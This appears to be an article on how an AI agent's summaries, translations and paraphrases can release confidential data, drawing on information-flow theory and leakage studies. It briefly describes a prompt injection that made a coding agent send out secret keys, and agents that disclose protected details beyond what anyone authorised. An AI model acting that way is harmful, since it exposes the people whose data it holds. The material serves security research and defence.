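# LLM summaries and paraphrases as declassification of sensitive data

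## When an agent rewrites data its reader may not see

In computer security, declassification (or downgrading) is the deliberate release of protected information to readers whom the rules would otherwise exclude. Governments declassify old files, and a statistics office declassifies data when it publishes an average computed from confidential returns. With large language models, a less deliberate form of declassification has become routine. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps and can call tools such as a mail program or a database. It can read a protected document, write a new text from it, and send that text to somebody who could not have opened the document. Nobody has copied the document, but whether its contents have been disclosed, and on whose authority, is harder to settle.

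*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The agent reads the whole mailbox, which the manager presumably isn't allowed to read. A *privileged agent* here is an AI agent that is allowed to read data that the recipient of its output is not. The term is relative, since the same assistant can be privileged towards an outside supplier but not towards a director who sees everything it sees. The *principals* are the people, organisations and agents on whose behalf somebody holds, reads or releases the data, and their interests can differ. The recipient can also be another agent. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, lists messages to other agents among the routes by which data escape,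 and adds that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires.

Theft of the source is a different problem, because the attacker gets the record itself. For example, in one of the attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses, instructions hidden in a code file made the coding agent Claude Code read secret keys and send them out inside network look-ups. Leakage of memorised training data is also different, because the secret comes from what the model absorbed in training, whereas a privileged agent reads it with permission during its task.

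### What an access check covers

Access control, the usual protection for confidential files, checks whether a program has the right to open a file when the program asks to read it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that these checks restrict the release of information but not where it goes afterwards. A system could grant access only to programs that will never pass the contents on improperly, but an access check cannot identify those programs. The problem is worse for an agent, because its job is to pass information on. Barring an assistant from the personnel files stops it from leaking them, but also from explaining or rearranging anything that depends on them.

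This problem predates language models by about half a century. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who legitimately gives data to a service program but doesn't want the program to pass it to the program's owner. A wrong answer from the service is visible to the customer, but a leak generally leaves no sign. One possible leak is through the bill, since the service can encode the customer's data in it and the owner must receive a copy. Restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer), but eliminating it takes much more. An agent's reply must also be sent, but it is free prose of any length.

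Lampson had a misbehaving service in mind, but an agent can do the same damage while trying to help. Costa and colleagues note that models misread what their users intend even when all the data are trustworthy. The person or agent receiving the information may also mean no harm. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, wrote that a military system has to stop users from reading files above their clearance and from getting at the contents indirectly by working with others who are allowed to read them. An outside agent gets at the contents indirectly when it puts a question to a privileged agent, even if it only needs to know when to send a lorry.

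### The Lindqvist memo

An invented case will make this concrete. A Swedish company holds a personnel memo. According to the memo, Maria Lindqvist, 47, head of the Gothenburg lab, is on leave for cancer treatment until 14 March, and closing the lab will save 3.1 million euros. The company's scheduling assistant is a privileged agent: it may read the memo, because it has to plan around absences. The company has postponed a delivery to the lab, and the scheduling agent of an outside supplier writes to ask why the delivery has moved. The assistant could send any of these:

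- a full translation, which renders the whole memo from Swedish into the supplier's English;
- a paraphrase without the name: "The 47-year-old head of the Gothenburg lab is on leave for cancer treatment until 14 March, and shutting the lab will save 3.1 million euros";
- a one-sentence summary: "The head of the lab is away for health reasons and the site is under review";
- the bare answer that 20 March is possible.

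The translation changes the wording but keeps every fact. The paraphrase drops the name but keeps the job title, which still identifies the person because the lab has only one head. The summary leaves out the name, age, diagnosis, date and sum of money, but it still reveals to an outsider that a particular person is ill and that the site's future is in doubt, which is arguably most of what the company wanted to keep private. The supplier asked for a reason, and the bare answer gives only the timing, which is enough to rebook a lorry.

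*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what agents should tell one another, describes a case in which one agent knows why a user is unavailable and another, which is coordinating a meeting, needs only one feasible time. The first agent could send the full rationale, a redacted summary, or a single time slot. Permissions on the source do not determine which it should send, because an agent may be allowed to inspect a record and still send more than the receiver needs for its task.

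### Labels and joins

Comparing the four replies precisely requires some terms, most of them from the 1970s and 1980s. A *sensitivity label* is a mark on data that records who may read it or how secret it is. The simplest scheme has two labels, public and secret. Denning describes a military scheme with four levels: unclassified, confidential, secret, and top secret. Information may move to a higher level but not to a lower one, so a secret report may quote an unclassified one, but not the reverse.

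Companies tend to care less about ranked levels of secrecy than about who may read the data, and a label can be the set of permitted readers. Removing readers from the set makes the label stricter, and the public label includes everybody. Suppose Lindqvist, her manager and the personnel director may read about her illness, while her manager, the personnel director and the finance director may read about the closure. Neither label is stricter than the other, because the first excludes the finance director and the second excludes Lindqvist.

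The *join* of several labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as each of them. If the labels form a ladder, the join is the higher rung, so public and secret join to secret. If the labels are sets of readers, the join is their overlap. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which tracks labels through the commands an agent runs on a computer, gives the example of one item open to users A, B and C and another open to B, C and D. Only B and C may read anything derived from both. In the Lindqvist case, the overlap is the manager and the personnel director. Lindqvist rightly may not read a text that combines her own illness with the plan to close her lab, because she isn't allowed to know about the plan.

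Denning argued that consistency requires combining labels this way. The result's label must be at least as strict as each input's, or else someone could remove a label by combining data. It need not be any stricter than that, because a reader allowed to see every input could combine them alone.

Kim and colleagues' matching rule for outgoing messages is that data may leave only if every recipient may read them. The supplier is on neither list. One way to treat rewritten text is to give it the labels of all its sources. This has its own drawbacks, but with those labels the rule blocks all four replies, including the one that gives only the date.

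### Noninterference

Blocking "20 March is possible" looks absurd. There is a strict sense, though, in which even the date gives something away. *Noninterference* is the property that what outsiders see stays the same whatever the secret is. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced it as a relation between groups of users: one group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. For a program with secret and public inputs, the usual test, which Sabelfeld and Myers describe, is to compare two runs that differ only in the secret and ask whether an outside observer could tell them apart. If R(s, q) is the reply to a question q when the secret is s, noninterference requires

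R(s, q) = R(s′, q) for every question q and every pair of secrets s and s′.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the comparison for an agent has to use the probabilities of its possible replies rather than two single replies.

If the memo mentioned a broken hip instead of cancer, the translation and the paraphrase would change, but the summary and the bare date would not. If it mentioned parental leave instead of illness, the summary would change too. If the leave ended on 14 May instead of 14 March, 20 March would presumably no longer be possible, so the assistant would have to name another day. All four replies therefore fail the noninterference test, although they reveal very different amounts about the memo. The test can't distinguish between them because noninterference is a yes-or-no property.

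The date fails even though it repeats nothing from the memo. Denning separated explicit flows, in which a program transfers a value derived from the secret into the output, from implicit flows, in which the secret only determines which instructions the program carries out. In the example, a program sets b to zero if a is zero and otherwise does nothing. Anyone who knows that b did not start at zero can check b afterwards to learn whether a was zero, even if the program did nothing. An agent can also leak information through an implicit flow. If an assistant gives reasons for every absence except medical ones, and replies that it cannot comment on those, that reply discloses an illness.

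### Declassification

Few useful systems satisfy noninterference. A login page violates it whenever it rejects a login attempt, because the rejection reveals that the correct password is not the one the visitor typed. Sabelfeld and Sands give this example in *Declassification*, along with an average salary computed from a secret list of salaries and a seller's system that reveals information once the buyer has paid. All three releases are intended. The deliberate release of information to readers whom its label would exclude is called *declassification*, and the *declassifier* is the person, program or model through which the information is released.

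The wording of a text does not show whether its release was a declassification or a leak. Suppose the personnel director decides that suppliers may learn feasible delivery dates and nothing else. An assistant that then writes "20 March is possible" carries out the director's decision. If the same assistant sends the one-sentence summary when its only instruction is to be helpful, it has decided for itself what to release, and probably nobody at the company knows there was a decision to make.

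Sabelfeld and Sands ask whether a deliberate release of information is safe, meaning that an attacker can't use the release mechanism to get more than was intended. They classify proposed policies by what may be released, by whom, where in the system and when. If a program releases the average salary, the intended release can be specified before the program runs, as the mean of a column. For a summary, the intended release is something like "whatever matters in this document", and the model determines what that includes as it writes.

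### Two intuitions about summaries

A summary offers some protection because it omits most of its source. No reader could confidently recover the diagnosis or the 3.1 million euros from the sixteen-word summary of the Lindqvist memo. When a secret consists of many details, as a customer list or an engineering drawing does, leaving most of them out protects it.

A summary is useful only because it keeps what matters, and what matters may be the secret. If a document were shortened by keeping one sentence in ten at random, any given secret sentence would have a one in ten chance of surviving. A competent summariser instead selects what is relevant to the request. If the label protects the reason a delivery has moved, and a user asks why it moved, the summariser will look for that reason. On this view, a summariser that finds the main point more reliably is more likely to disclose secrets, unless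 somebody has told it which points to leave out.

The second intuition seems clearly stronger when the secret is short. "Cancer" is one word, and whether the lab will close is a yes or no, so any summary has room for both.

How much usefulness the company must give up to keep sensitive details out of its agent's answers depends on the question. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a persistent tension in which an agent's answers become less useful the more it redacts, abstracts or withholds. The supplier who needs to rebook a lorry loses almost nothing, because the date alone is enough. But if the supplier asks whether to sign a five-year contract to serve the Gothenburg lab, the planned closure is the fact it most needs. An honest and useful reply would reveal the closure, and a conspicuous refusal may do so too.

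Removing sensitive words does not reliably hide sensitive information. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent can remove terms such as "medical" or "legal" from an account of someone's availability and still reveal the private reason, because the pattern of the remaining times may show it. For example, a calendar that blocks the same morning every third week for six months may suggest medical treatment even if the entries have no labels. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly excluded from their approach what a reader can infer, by logic or statistics, from information the reader is entitled to have. A supplier who is entitled only to delivery dates, but is told each time that the lab's head will be back a little later than planned, may guess the reason without being told.

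## What may be released, by whom, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands published the final version of their classification by what, who, where and when as a journal article in 2009. They separate the four dimensions because an attacker can get around a policy that settles one and leaves another open. Their theory deals only with programs, whose steps somebody has written out in advance. Nobody writes out the steps by which a language model composes a summary, so applying the theory to a model is an extrapolation that they did not make, and only part of the theory carries over well.

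### What: sorting secrets into groups

Suppose the secret is Maria Lindqvist's age, 47. A supplier who knows nothing about it can't tell 47 from any other age, so all possible ages form a single group. If the supplier knows the exact age, each age is its own group. A supplier who knows only whether the age is odd or even can tell 47 from 46 but not from 45.

Sabelfeld and Sands model an attacker's knowledge by such a grouping, which mathematicians call an equivalence relation. *All* is the relation that puts every value in one group, and *Id* (for identity) puts each value in its own. The odd and even numbers give the relation *Parity*:

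m Parity n if and only if m mod 2 = n mod 2,

where m mod 2 is the remainder of m on division by 2. If the company is willing to reveal whether the age is odd or even, and nothing else, a program s that turns the age into a public output complies when

m Parity n implies s(m) = s(n), for all ages m and n.

If two ages have the same parity, the public must see the same output for both. This is written s : Parity ⇒ Id. A program that prints the age's remainder on division by 2 meets this requirement, but one that prints the remainder on division by 4 does not, because 45 and 47 are both odd but leave remainders of 1 and 3.

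Noninterference is the special case All ⇒ Id. All relates every secret to every other, so the output must be the same for all of them. The policy Id ⇒ Id permits everything, because it holds for any program, including one that prints the age.

The same notation can express a policy for the whole Lindqvist memo, in which two memos are related if they lead to the same earliest delivery date. If the supplier delivers once a week, a memo with leave until 14 March and one with leave until 16 March may both lead to 20 March. The bare answer "20 March is possible" complies with this policy. The one-sentence summary violates it because the summary also varies with the reason for the leave.

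A summarising model also sorts memos into groups. Two memos belong to the same group if the model would write the same summaries of both, with the same probabilities. Sabelfeld and Sands note that their framework extends to probabilistic systems. The difficulty is that nobody chose these groups. A programmer can often tell from the code which secrets lead to the same output, but the only way to learn a model's grouping is to change the memo, run the model again and compare the results. Counting the groups would measure, in bits, how much an output can reveal, which is practical for narrow formats but hopeless for free prose.

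### Escape hatches

For programs that do many things besides releasing data, Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, let the programmer mark the expressions whose values may leave. These are the program's *escape hatches*. A program with escape hatches e₁, …, eₙ satisfies *delimited release* if the following holds for any two starting states M₁ and M₂ of its memory:

if M₁ and M₂ agree on all public data, and eᵢ(M₁) = eᵢ(M₂) for every i, then the two runs end with the same public data.

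So whatever a reader learns from the run, the reader could have learnt from the public data and the escape hatches alone.

Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that releases an average salary. The programmer marks (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n for release, where each h is one employee's salary. An attacker who can insert code first overwrites every salary with that of one employee, so the marked expression then yields that employee's pay. Sabelfeld and Myers call this *laundering*, which means using a permitted release to get out something else. Delimited release rules it out by evaluating the marked expression, or escape hatch, in the starting state and requiring the same output whenever that value is the same. With two employees, salaries of 2 and 3 have the same average as salaries of 3 and 2, but the attacked program publishes 2 in one case and 3 in the other, so it is rejected.

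The definition can't express a policy that lets a program release either of two secrets but not both, although Sabelfeld and Myers suggest an extension that could. A company might well want to let a supplier learn that somebody is on sick leave or who heads the lab, but not both.

To apply delimited release to the scheduling assistant, somebody has to write down an escape hatch, such as "the earliest delivery date after the head's return". A policy that the model may release its summary, written as declassify(summary(memo)), restricts nothing about the content. It requires only that if two memos have the same summary, the supplier sees the same summary. Any summariser meets this requirement, including one that copies out the memo.

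### Translation as an invertible function

An escape hatch only defines which secrets a reader may tell apart. Sabelfeld and Sands draw a conclusion from this that is important for rewritten text. If f is invertible, so that x can always be recovered from f(x), then releasing f(e) is the same policy as releasing e, because two states agree on f(e) exactly when they agree on e. A program that declassifies f(h) and then publishes h therefore counts as secure, since h adds nothing to what was already released.

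A faithful translation is such a function, or close to one. If different Swedish memos always yield different English memos, and a reader can recover the Swedish from the English, then permission to send the translation is permission to send the original. The personnel director could not coherently approve one and forbid the other on grounds of secrecy. Sabelfeld and Sands had codes and hashes in mind (a hash is a short scrambled fingerprint of some data), and extending their remark to human languages is an inference. If anything, the argument is stronger for translation. The theory overstates the leak from a good hash, since recovering the input may take more computing power than anybody has. Translating back takes little computing, and the supplier doesn't need to do it because he reads English.

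Real translation is not fully invertible, and how much it loses depends mostly on the language. To measure the loss, researchers have a model translate a text into one or more other languages and back, and a judge compares the result with the original. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) did this with 200 texts and eight sequences of languages, using an error-based scale on which 80 or more usually counts as faithful. Leading open models scored above 88 on sequences of widely used languages and below 50 on sequences of languages with little training text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on 29 target languages and found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of web text. It also found that the gap between languages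 is narrowing with successive models. Repeated translation does little harm between similar languages. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) translated texts repeatedly and found that the loss of factual accuracy per step stayed close to zero when both languages used the Latin script, and was worst for Thai.

Translation between Swedish and English would therefore presumably preserve almost all of the memo's content. When translation does lose content, the loss is not a safeguard, because errors occur wherever the model is weak, which may not be where the diagnosis appears.

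Translation removes style fairly reliably. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) translates text into Japanese and back because this replaces the wording and keeps the content, and it cites earlier findings that translation strips out traits of the author. Translating an anonymous complaint may therefore partly hide who wrote it, but it does not hide secrets in the complaint itself.

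Paraphrase in the same language shows a similar split between wording and content, with most of the exact wording lost. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) had three small models paraphrase Reddit comments and trained another model to reconstruct the originals. They measured the overlap in word sequences with BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100. For human-written comments, the paraphrases scored 8 against the originals, and the best of 100 reconstructions scored 25. For model-written comments, the figures were 17 and 51. The reconstruction scores overstate what an attacker could do, because picking the best reconstruction requires the original.

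The paraphrases of human comments mostly kept the original meaning. Before any attempt at reconstruction, they scored 0.82 against the originals on a similarity measure where 1 is identical. That score is partly due to selection, since Rivera Soto and colleagues kept only paraphrases that scored at least 0.7, and paraphrases with a high average similarity can still contain a wrong date or omit a name. But a company that sends a paraphrase usually wants it to keep the meaning, and would make the same selection if it could.

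An invertible rewriting releases everything in the original, but one that isn't invertible may still release the secret, because the information it leaves out may be something else. The one-sentence summary of the Lindqvist memo is far from invertible, since thousands of different memos would fit it. It still reveals that the head of the lab is unwell, because that is true in every one of those memos.

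### Who: owners and attackers

A policy can state exactly what information may be released and still fail because the wrong party controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number at each purchase, for its records. If the policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and learn a sixteen-digit number in four purchases.

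A conversation with an agent has the same weakness. Suppose the scheduling assistant may answer yes or no when asked whether the lab can take a delivery on a given day. Each answer is harmless and releases only what the policy allows. But a supplier who halves the range of possible days each time can find the exact day Lindqvist's leave ends, anywhere within a year, in nine questions.

Two lines of work address control over release, and they concern different parties. The first concerns the owners of the data. In the older military schemes, a single trusted authority declassifies. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) presents a scheme for parties who don't trust each other, in which each part of a label names an owner and the readers that owner permits. Every owner named in the label must permit a reader, and each owner can relax only its own part.

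In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov give the example of Bob, who uses a tax program from a firm called Preparer. Bob's figures carry the label {Bob: Bob}, and the firm's secret database carries {Preparer: Preparer}. Anything the program computes from both carries {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, which nobody may read. The program runs with Preparer's authority, so it can remove Preparer's part of the label and give Bob his finished form. It can't remove Bob's part, so the firm never sees his income. The form reveals a little about the database, which Preparer can accept if its fee for each form exceeds the value of what a customer learns from the form. Myers and Liskov also recommend that only a small routine inside the program have the authority to release data, which reduces the risk of accidental release.

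Carried over to the memo, Lindqvist might own the restriction on her illness and the company the restriction on the closure:

{Lindqvist: Lindqvist, manager, personnel director; company: manager, personnel director, finance director}.

An assistant acting for the company could then tell a supplier about the closure, if the company agreed, but would need Lindqvist's consent to mention her health. Releasing the sentence "The head of the lab is away for health reasons and the site is under review" requires both permissions. An assistant that runs under one company account and holds the whole memo as one piece of text cannot keep the two permissions separate. Ownership also complicates escape hatches, because an average over many people's data has many owners. *Decentralized Delimited Release* combines ownership with escape hatches, and distinguishes the average grade in an exam, which is meant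 to be released, from the individual grades, which are not.

The other line of work is about attackers. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced the requirement that an active attacker, who can change some of the system's inputs or code, must learn no more from a release than a passive one who merely watches. More exactly, if a passive attacker can't distinguish two secrets, no active attacker may be able to distinguish them either. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a two-line program:

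if x then y := declassify(z), else do nothing.

Here x and y are public and z is secret. An attacker who can set x controls whether a release happens, and one who can get another secret copied into z controls what is released. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither. This requirement is stronger than checking who may declassify, because it also rules out influencing someone who is allowed to declassify.

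Almost any assistant that answers questions from outside fails that standard, even without a malicious user. The supplier's question determines whether the illness or the closure is revealed, so it serves as both x and z. Myers and colleagues recognised that full robustness is too strict for many useful systems. They defined a weaker version, *qualified robustness*, in which the designer can explicitly *endorse* an untrusted input, treating it as trusted for a particular decision. Letting the supplier choose one of five delivery slots would endorse that choice. Free-form questions are hard to endorse usefully because there is no list of the choices they contain. Attackers who write text to steer a summary exploit the same weakness.

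Robustness does not limit how much is released. A company newsletter that printed the whole memo every Monday, regardless of what anyone asked, would be robust. The definition is also relative to a particular attacker, and the supplier, the company and Lindqvist might each name a different attacker. Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, extend the definition to such cases of mutual distrust.

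### Where: one gate for everything

Information flow is normally transitive in these models, so information that may go from A to B and from B to C may also go directly from A to C. *Intransitive noninterference* drops this rule so that all releases pass through a declassifier, where they can be checked. Secret data may go to the declassifier, and the declassifier may send to the public, but secret data may not go to the public directly. Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish this restriction on the levels between which data may move from a restriction on the code, which allows only specially marked statements to release data.

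A program can meet a restriction on "what" is released while violating one on "where". For example, a program might contain a marked release of the square of a secret h in a branch that never runs, and an unmarked statement that publishes the same square in the branch that always runs. Delimited release accepts this program because it reveals only the square, but the unmarked statement bypasses any check or log attached to the marked one. *Localized Delimited Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) combined the two dimensions for this sort of reason, and *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security* (Mantel and Reinhard, 2007) proposed further conditions that cover both.

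Besides its reply, an agent writes search queries, arguments to tools, log entries and notes to its own memory, any of which may reveal part of the memo to someone who shouldn't see it. Engineers can route all of these through one component. Of the four dimensions, "where" carries over most directly from programs, because it concerns the software around the model. *GIF* (2026) describes a system that labels the tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads, estimates how much each labelled token influenced what the model wrote, and passes the estimate to a declassifier that allows or denies the action. The user's request may require private information, so a simple threshold on influence is inadequate as the final rule, and the system can use a second language model as the declassifier.

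If the summariser itself is treated as the declassifier, secrets go into the model and only the model's output comes out. This arrangement would satisfy intransitive noninterference even if the model repeated the secrets word for word.

### When: after a condition, after a time, or rarely

Sabelfeld and Sands find three kinds of policy about time. The simplest makes a release depend on another event, such as the arrival of a buyer's payment. The second requires that an attacker can't get the secret before some very long computation has finished, which is the sort of guarantee encryption gives. The third, which they classify under time with some hesitation, requires the probability of a leak to be below a small number ε.

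Event conditions clearly suit the memo. The company might permit any mention of the closure once it has told the staff. To follow such a rule, the assistant needs a reliable source, such as a calendar entry or a database flag, to confirm that the announcement has happened, because the model's own impression isn't reliable. The condition also must not depend on a secret, because the assistant's silence would then reveal that secret.

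Guarantees from long computation have no counterpart in a readable summary, which gives up its contents as fast as somebody can read.

The small-probability kind seems to suit models because their output is random, but a bound on the risk per reply is useful only with a bound on the number of replies, since attackers can ask again. A developer may be able to show that the diagnosis appears in only one reply in a thousand. If each reply carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one disclosure in 1,000 replies is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

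### Four checks on a policy

Besides the dimensions, Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles as sanity checks on any definition of secure release. A definition may break one for good reason, but they treat a breach as a sign of a possible vulnerability. The principles apply to definitions, not to single programs, so using them to test a summariser is again an analogy, in which the instructions and permissions it runs under take the place of the definition.

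*Conservativity* requires that where nothing is declassified, the definition reduces to noninterference. A good test is therefore to give the assistant no permission to release anything from the memo, prepare pairs of memos that differ only in the secret, ask the same questions about both many times, and compare how often each kind of reply occurs. A clear difference, including one in how often the assistant refuses, proves a leak. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because even if a thousand independent runs produce no disclosure, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at 95 per cent confidence.

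*Non-occlusion* requires that a permitted release can't mask another leak. Delimited release fails this check, as the program with the marked branch that never runs shows. An assistant might write "20 March is possible, provided her treatment ends on time", where only the first half is authorised. The test compares replies to pairs of memos that agree on the authorised fact, here the earliest delivery date, and differ in everything else. If the replies differ systematically, they reveal something besides the date. But the tester can build such pairs only if somebody has stated the authorised fact. If the permission is for "a summary", the test can't be applied, because any difference between two replies may be a legitimate difference between two summaries.

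*Monotonicity of release* holds that adding a declassification to a secure program can't make it insecure. In the programming languages Sabelfeld and Sands discuss, marking an expression for release normally leaves the computation unchanged and only relaxes the standard for judging it. But a permission in a prompt is part of the model's input, so adding "you may tell suppliers when staff will be back" changes what the model writes, and might well lead it to add why they are away, which it did not mention before. A tester can look for such disclosures by comparing replies with and without the permission, but there is no general reason to expect a model to satisfy the principle.

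The remaining principle, *semantic consistency*, fits LLMs worst. It requires that if part of a program declassifies nothing, replacing that part with equivalent code doesn't change whether the program is secure. Computer scientists can define when two pieces of code are equivalent, so that x + 1 and 1 + x count as the same, but there is no such definition for instructions like "don't mention health" and "leave out anything medical". Rewording an instruction to see whether the leaks change is worth doing, but a change could mean either that the model is inconsistent or that the two instructions meant different things.

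### What a summarisation prompt leaves open

The instruction "Summarise this memo for the supplier" limits *what* may be released only to a summary, an escape hatch that excludes none of the memo's content. It doesn't specify *who* must consent to the release as the content's owner, and it lets the supplier's question shape the answer. It doesn't restrict *where* the content may go, so the same content may also end up in a search query or a log, and it sets no condition on *when*. The release is uncontrolled, even if the summary turns out to be harmless, because nobody has fixed any of these four dimensions and the outcome on each depends on what the model happens to do.

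One can object that few real agents run on a bare instruction. The operator's standing instructions may forbid health information, the access system records for whom the agent works, and the message has a named recipient. These details do specify something about the release. A ban on health information partly specifies "what" by excluding a topic, and instructions that outrank the supplier's messages partly specify "who". The recipient belongs under "where", because Sabelfeld and Sands count the level to which data may go as part of the location of a release and use "who" for control. A sentence such as "don't discuss the site before the announcement" adds a "when".

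The objection is correct, but even rough restrictions on content can help a lot. Xu and colleagues had attackers guess a private fact from the internal messages of a group of agents. When the agents shared everything, the most successful attacker was 33 percentage points more accurate than with the public result alone. When a filter cut the messages down to what the task required, the advantage fell to 6 points.

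The partial rules are still vague in important borderline cases. "Away until 14 March", for example, may or may not be health information, and its classification is left to the model. The rules are also only instructions to the same component whose output they are meant to restrict, so the model may not follow even a clear rule. Xu and colleagues' second experiment shows how much enforcement outside the model matters. They kept the released text the same and varied only what happened to it afterwards: forwarding, logging, storage in memory, and retrieval after it had expired. When a well-chosen text was the only protection, 99.9 per cent of the forbidden uses went through. This fell to 0.4 per cent when software attached a contract to the text, specifying its purpose, recipient, permitted fields, lifetime and onward uses, and checked every later operation against it.

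*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, specifies these dimensions more narrowly. It ties each release to one sender, one destination, one exact text, particular versions of the sources and a particular policy, and each permission can be used only once. The design does not claim to provide noninterference, and it can't control what the recipient does after delivery. The text must also be finished before a permission can be tied to it, so somebody or something still has to judge whether that text should be released.

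## Names, figures and other details that survive rewriting

A reviewer deciding whether to release a rewritten text can start by listing the protected details in the source and checking how many the text still states. *Residual leakage* is protected content that remains in the rewritten text in the same or nearly the same words. Facts that a reader can infer from hints are a separate problem and need different tests. Researchers have measured residual leakage since 2023, mostly for names and other personal identifiers. Their results depend heavily on which details they list and how they count what remains.

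### Identities put back into hospital and asylum records

Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, studied summaries in the most detail. They needed documents full of personal details, which hospitals and courts don't publish, so they added invented details to two published, anonymised collections, one of hospital notes and one of refugee cases. A program generated a profile for each document, with a name, age, gender, race, address, and date and place of birth. GPT-4o then wrote these details into the text where the originals had been removed. The researchers tracked names, gender, race, dates and places.

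They used three measures of leakage. The *private token ratio* compares the private tokens in the summary with those in its source, and the *leaked documents ratio* counts the summaries that leak anything at all:

private token ratio = private tokens leaked in the summary / private tokens in the source

leaked documents ratio = summaries with at least one leaked private token / all source documents

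Hughes and colleagues count a true positive when an identifier appears in both the source and the summary, and they report the *true positive rate* separately for each kind of identifier.

The first two measures can give very different impressions of the same summaries. When Hughes and colleagues told DeepSeek-Chat to leave out personal information, its summaries of hospital notes kept only 1.9 per cent of the private tokens, but 47 per cent of the summaries contained at least one. A hospital note in the collection has about 61 identifiers on average, so 2 per cent is roughly one identifier per note. If that one is the patient's name, removing the other 60 does little to protect the patient.

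Hughes and colleagues compared six prompting methods. The table gives the leaked documents ratio, as a percentage, for the two strongest models they tested.

| Prompting method | DeepSeek-Chat, hospital | GPT-4o, hospital | DeepSeek-Chat, asylum | GPT-4o, asylum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, no mention of privacy | 99.6 | 99.9 | 86.0 | 88.8 |
| Summary with an instruction to omit personal details | 47.4 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 86.2 |
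| The same, with examples | 62.0 | 73.6 | 45.6 | 81.6 |
| Anonymise, then summarise | 88.1 | 84.2 | 42.9 | 70.4 |
| Summarise, then anonymise | 71.6 | 74.9 | 21.1 | 67.1 |
| Chain of thought, then a private summary | 83.8 | 83.5 | 66.7 | 84.2 |

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model reason in steps before it answers. Here the model first answered questions such as whether the text mentioned a person's race or any dates, then wrote its summary from the document and those answers. For both models and both collections, this leaked more than summarising first and anonymising afterwards. The likely reason is that the model writes the final text from the full source plus a list of everything it should omit, and that list can end up in the output. One DeepSeek-Chat summary included a note headed "Removed PII" (personally identifiable information) that gave the patient's first name and age. When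 the model summarises first, the anonymising step works from only a short summary, from which most identifiers have already gone, and involves no other task. Anonymising first is harder because the model has to catch every identifier in a document of around 2,000 words.

Summarising first was not always better. On hospital notes, both models did better with the plain instruction to omit personal details, and the open model Llama-3.3 70B leaked in fewer summaries with chain of thought (57 per cent) than with the two-step method (84 per cent).

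Hughes and colleagues also fine-tuned (trained further) the smaller open models on pairs of identity-bearing documents and anonymous summaries. This produced some of the study's best and worst results. With the plain private instruction, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B leaked in 0.7 per cent of its asylum summaries but 99 per cent of its hospital summaries. With chain of thought, it leaked in 97 per cent of asylum summaries and 11 per cent of hospital summaries. A low leakage rate with one kind of document and one prompt was evidently a very poor guide to the rate with another.

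### Doctors, pronouns and a human check

As a human baseline, two doctors wrote private summaries of 74 of the hospital documents. No names, dates, locations or races survived in them, but gender did, at a true positive rate of 4 per cent, because the doctors sometimes wrote "he" or "she". On the same documents, GPT-4o came close to the doctors except on location, where it was much worse. It leaked location at 12.4 per cent, gender at 8 per cent, and nothing in the other categories. DeepSeek-Chat leaked gender at 16.3 per cent, names and dates at 2 per cent each, and location at 1 per cent.

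Human readers marked sentences such as "She presented with sudden-onset severe headache" as revealing gender, but both automatic detectors missed them. One was Presidio, a widely used tool that looks for recognisable types of personal data, such as names and places. Such a tool is unlikely to flag a pronoun, which is an ordinary grammatical word. The other was GPT-4o, which missed these sentences even though its instructions explicitly listed "he" and "she" as private. The automatic figures for gender are therefore probably too low. Detectors can miss names as well. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) describes models that overlook ambiguous names and leave them in summaries of chatbot conversations.

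Three people then checked two summaries of each of 100 documents, one by DeepSeek-Chat and one by a fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B. In 95 pairs, they found no personal detail from the source. All five leaks came from the Llama model. This is encouraging, but Hughes and colleagues had picked these two models because they leaked least.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the automatic count, which found a leak in at least a fifth of DeepSeek-Chat's summaries under every prompt. The human tally shows no leaks for DeepSeek-Chat even though readers marked one of its sentences, so the tally presumably leaves out pronouns. But pronouns can't explain the whole gap, because the automatic detector also tended to miss them. The detector may have counted details that readers didn't mark. In 13 of the pairs, at least one summary contained personal details that were not in the source. An invented name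 discloses nothing about the patient, but the recipient can't tell that it is invented, and it may belong to somebody else.

### A secret in the meeting summary

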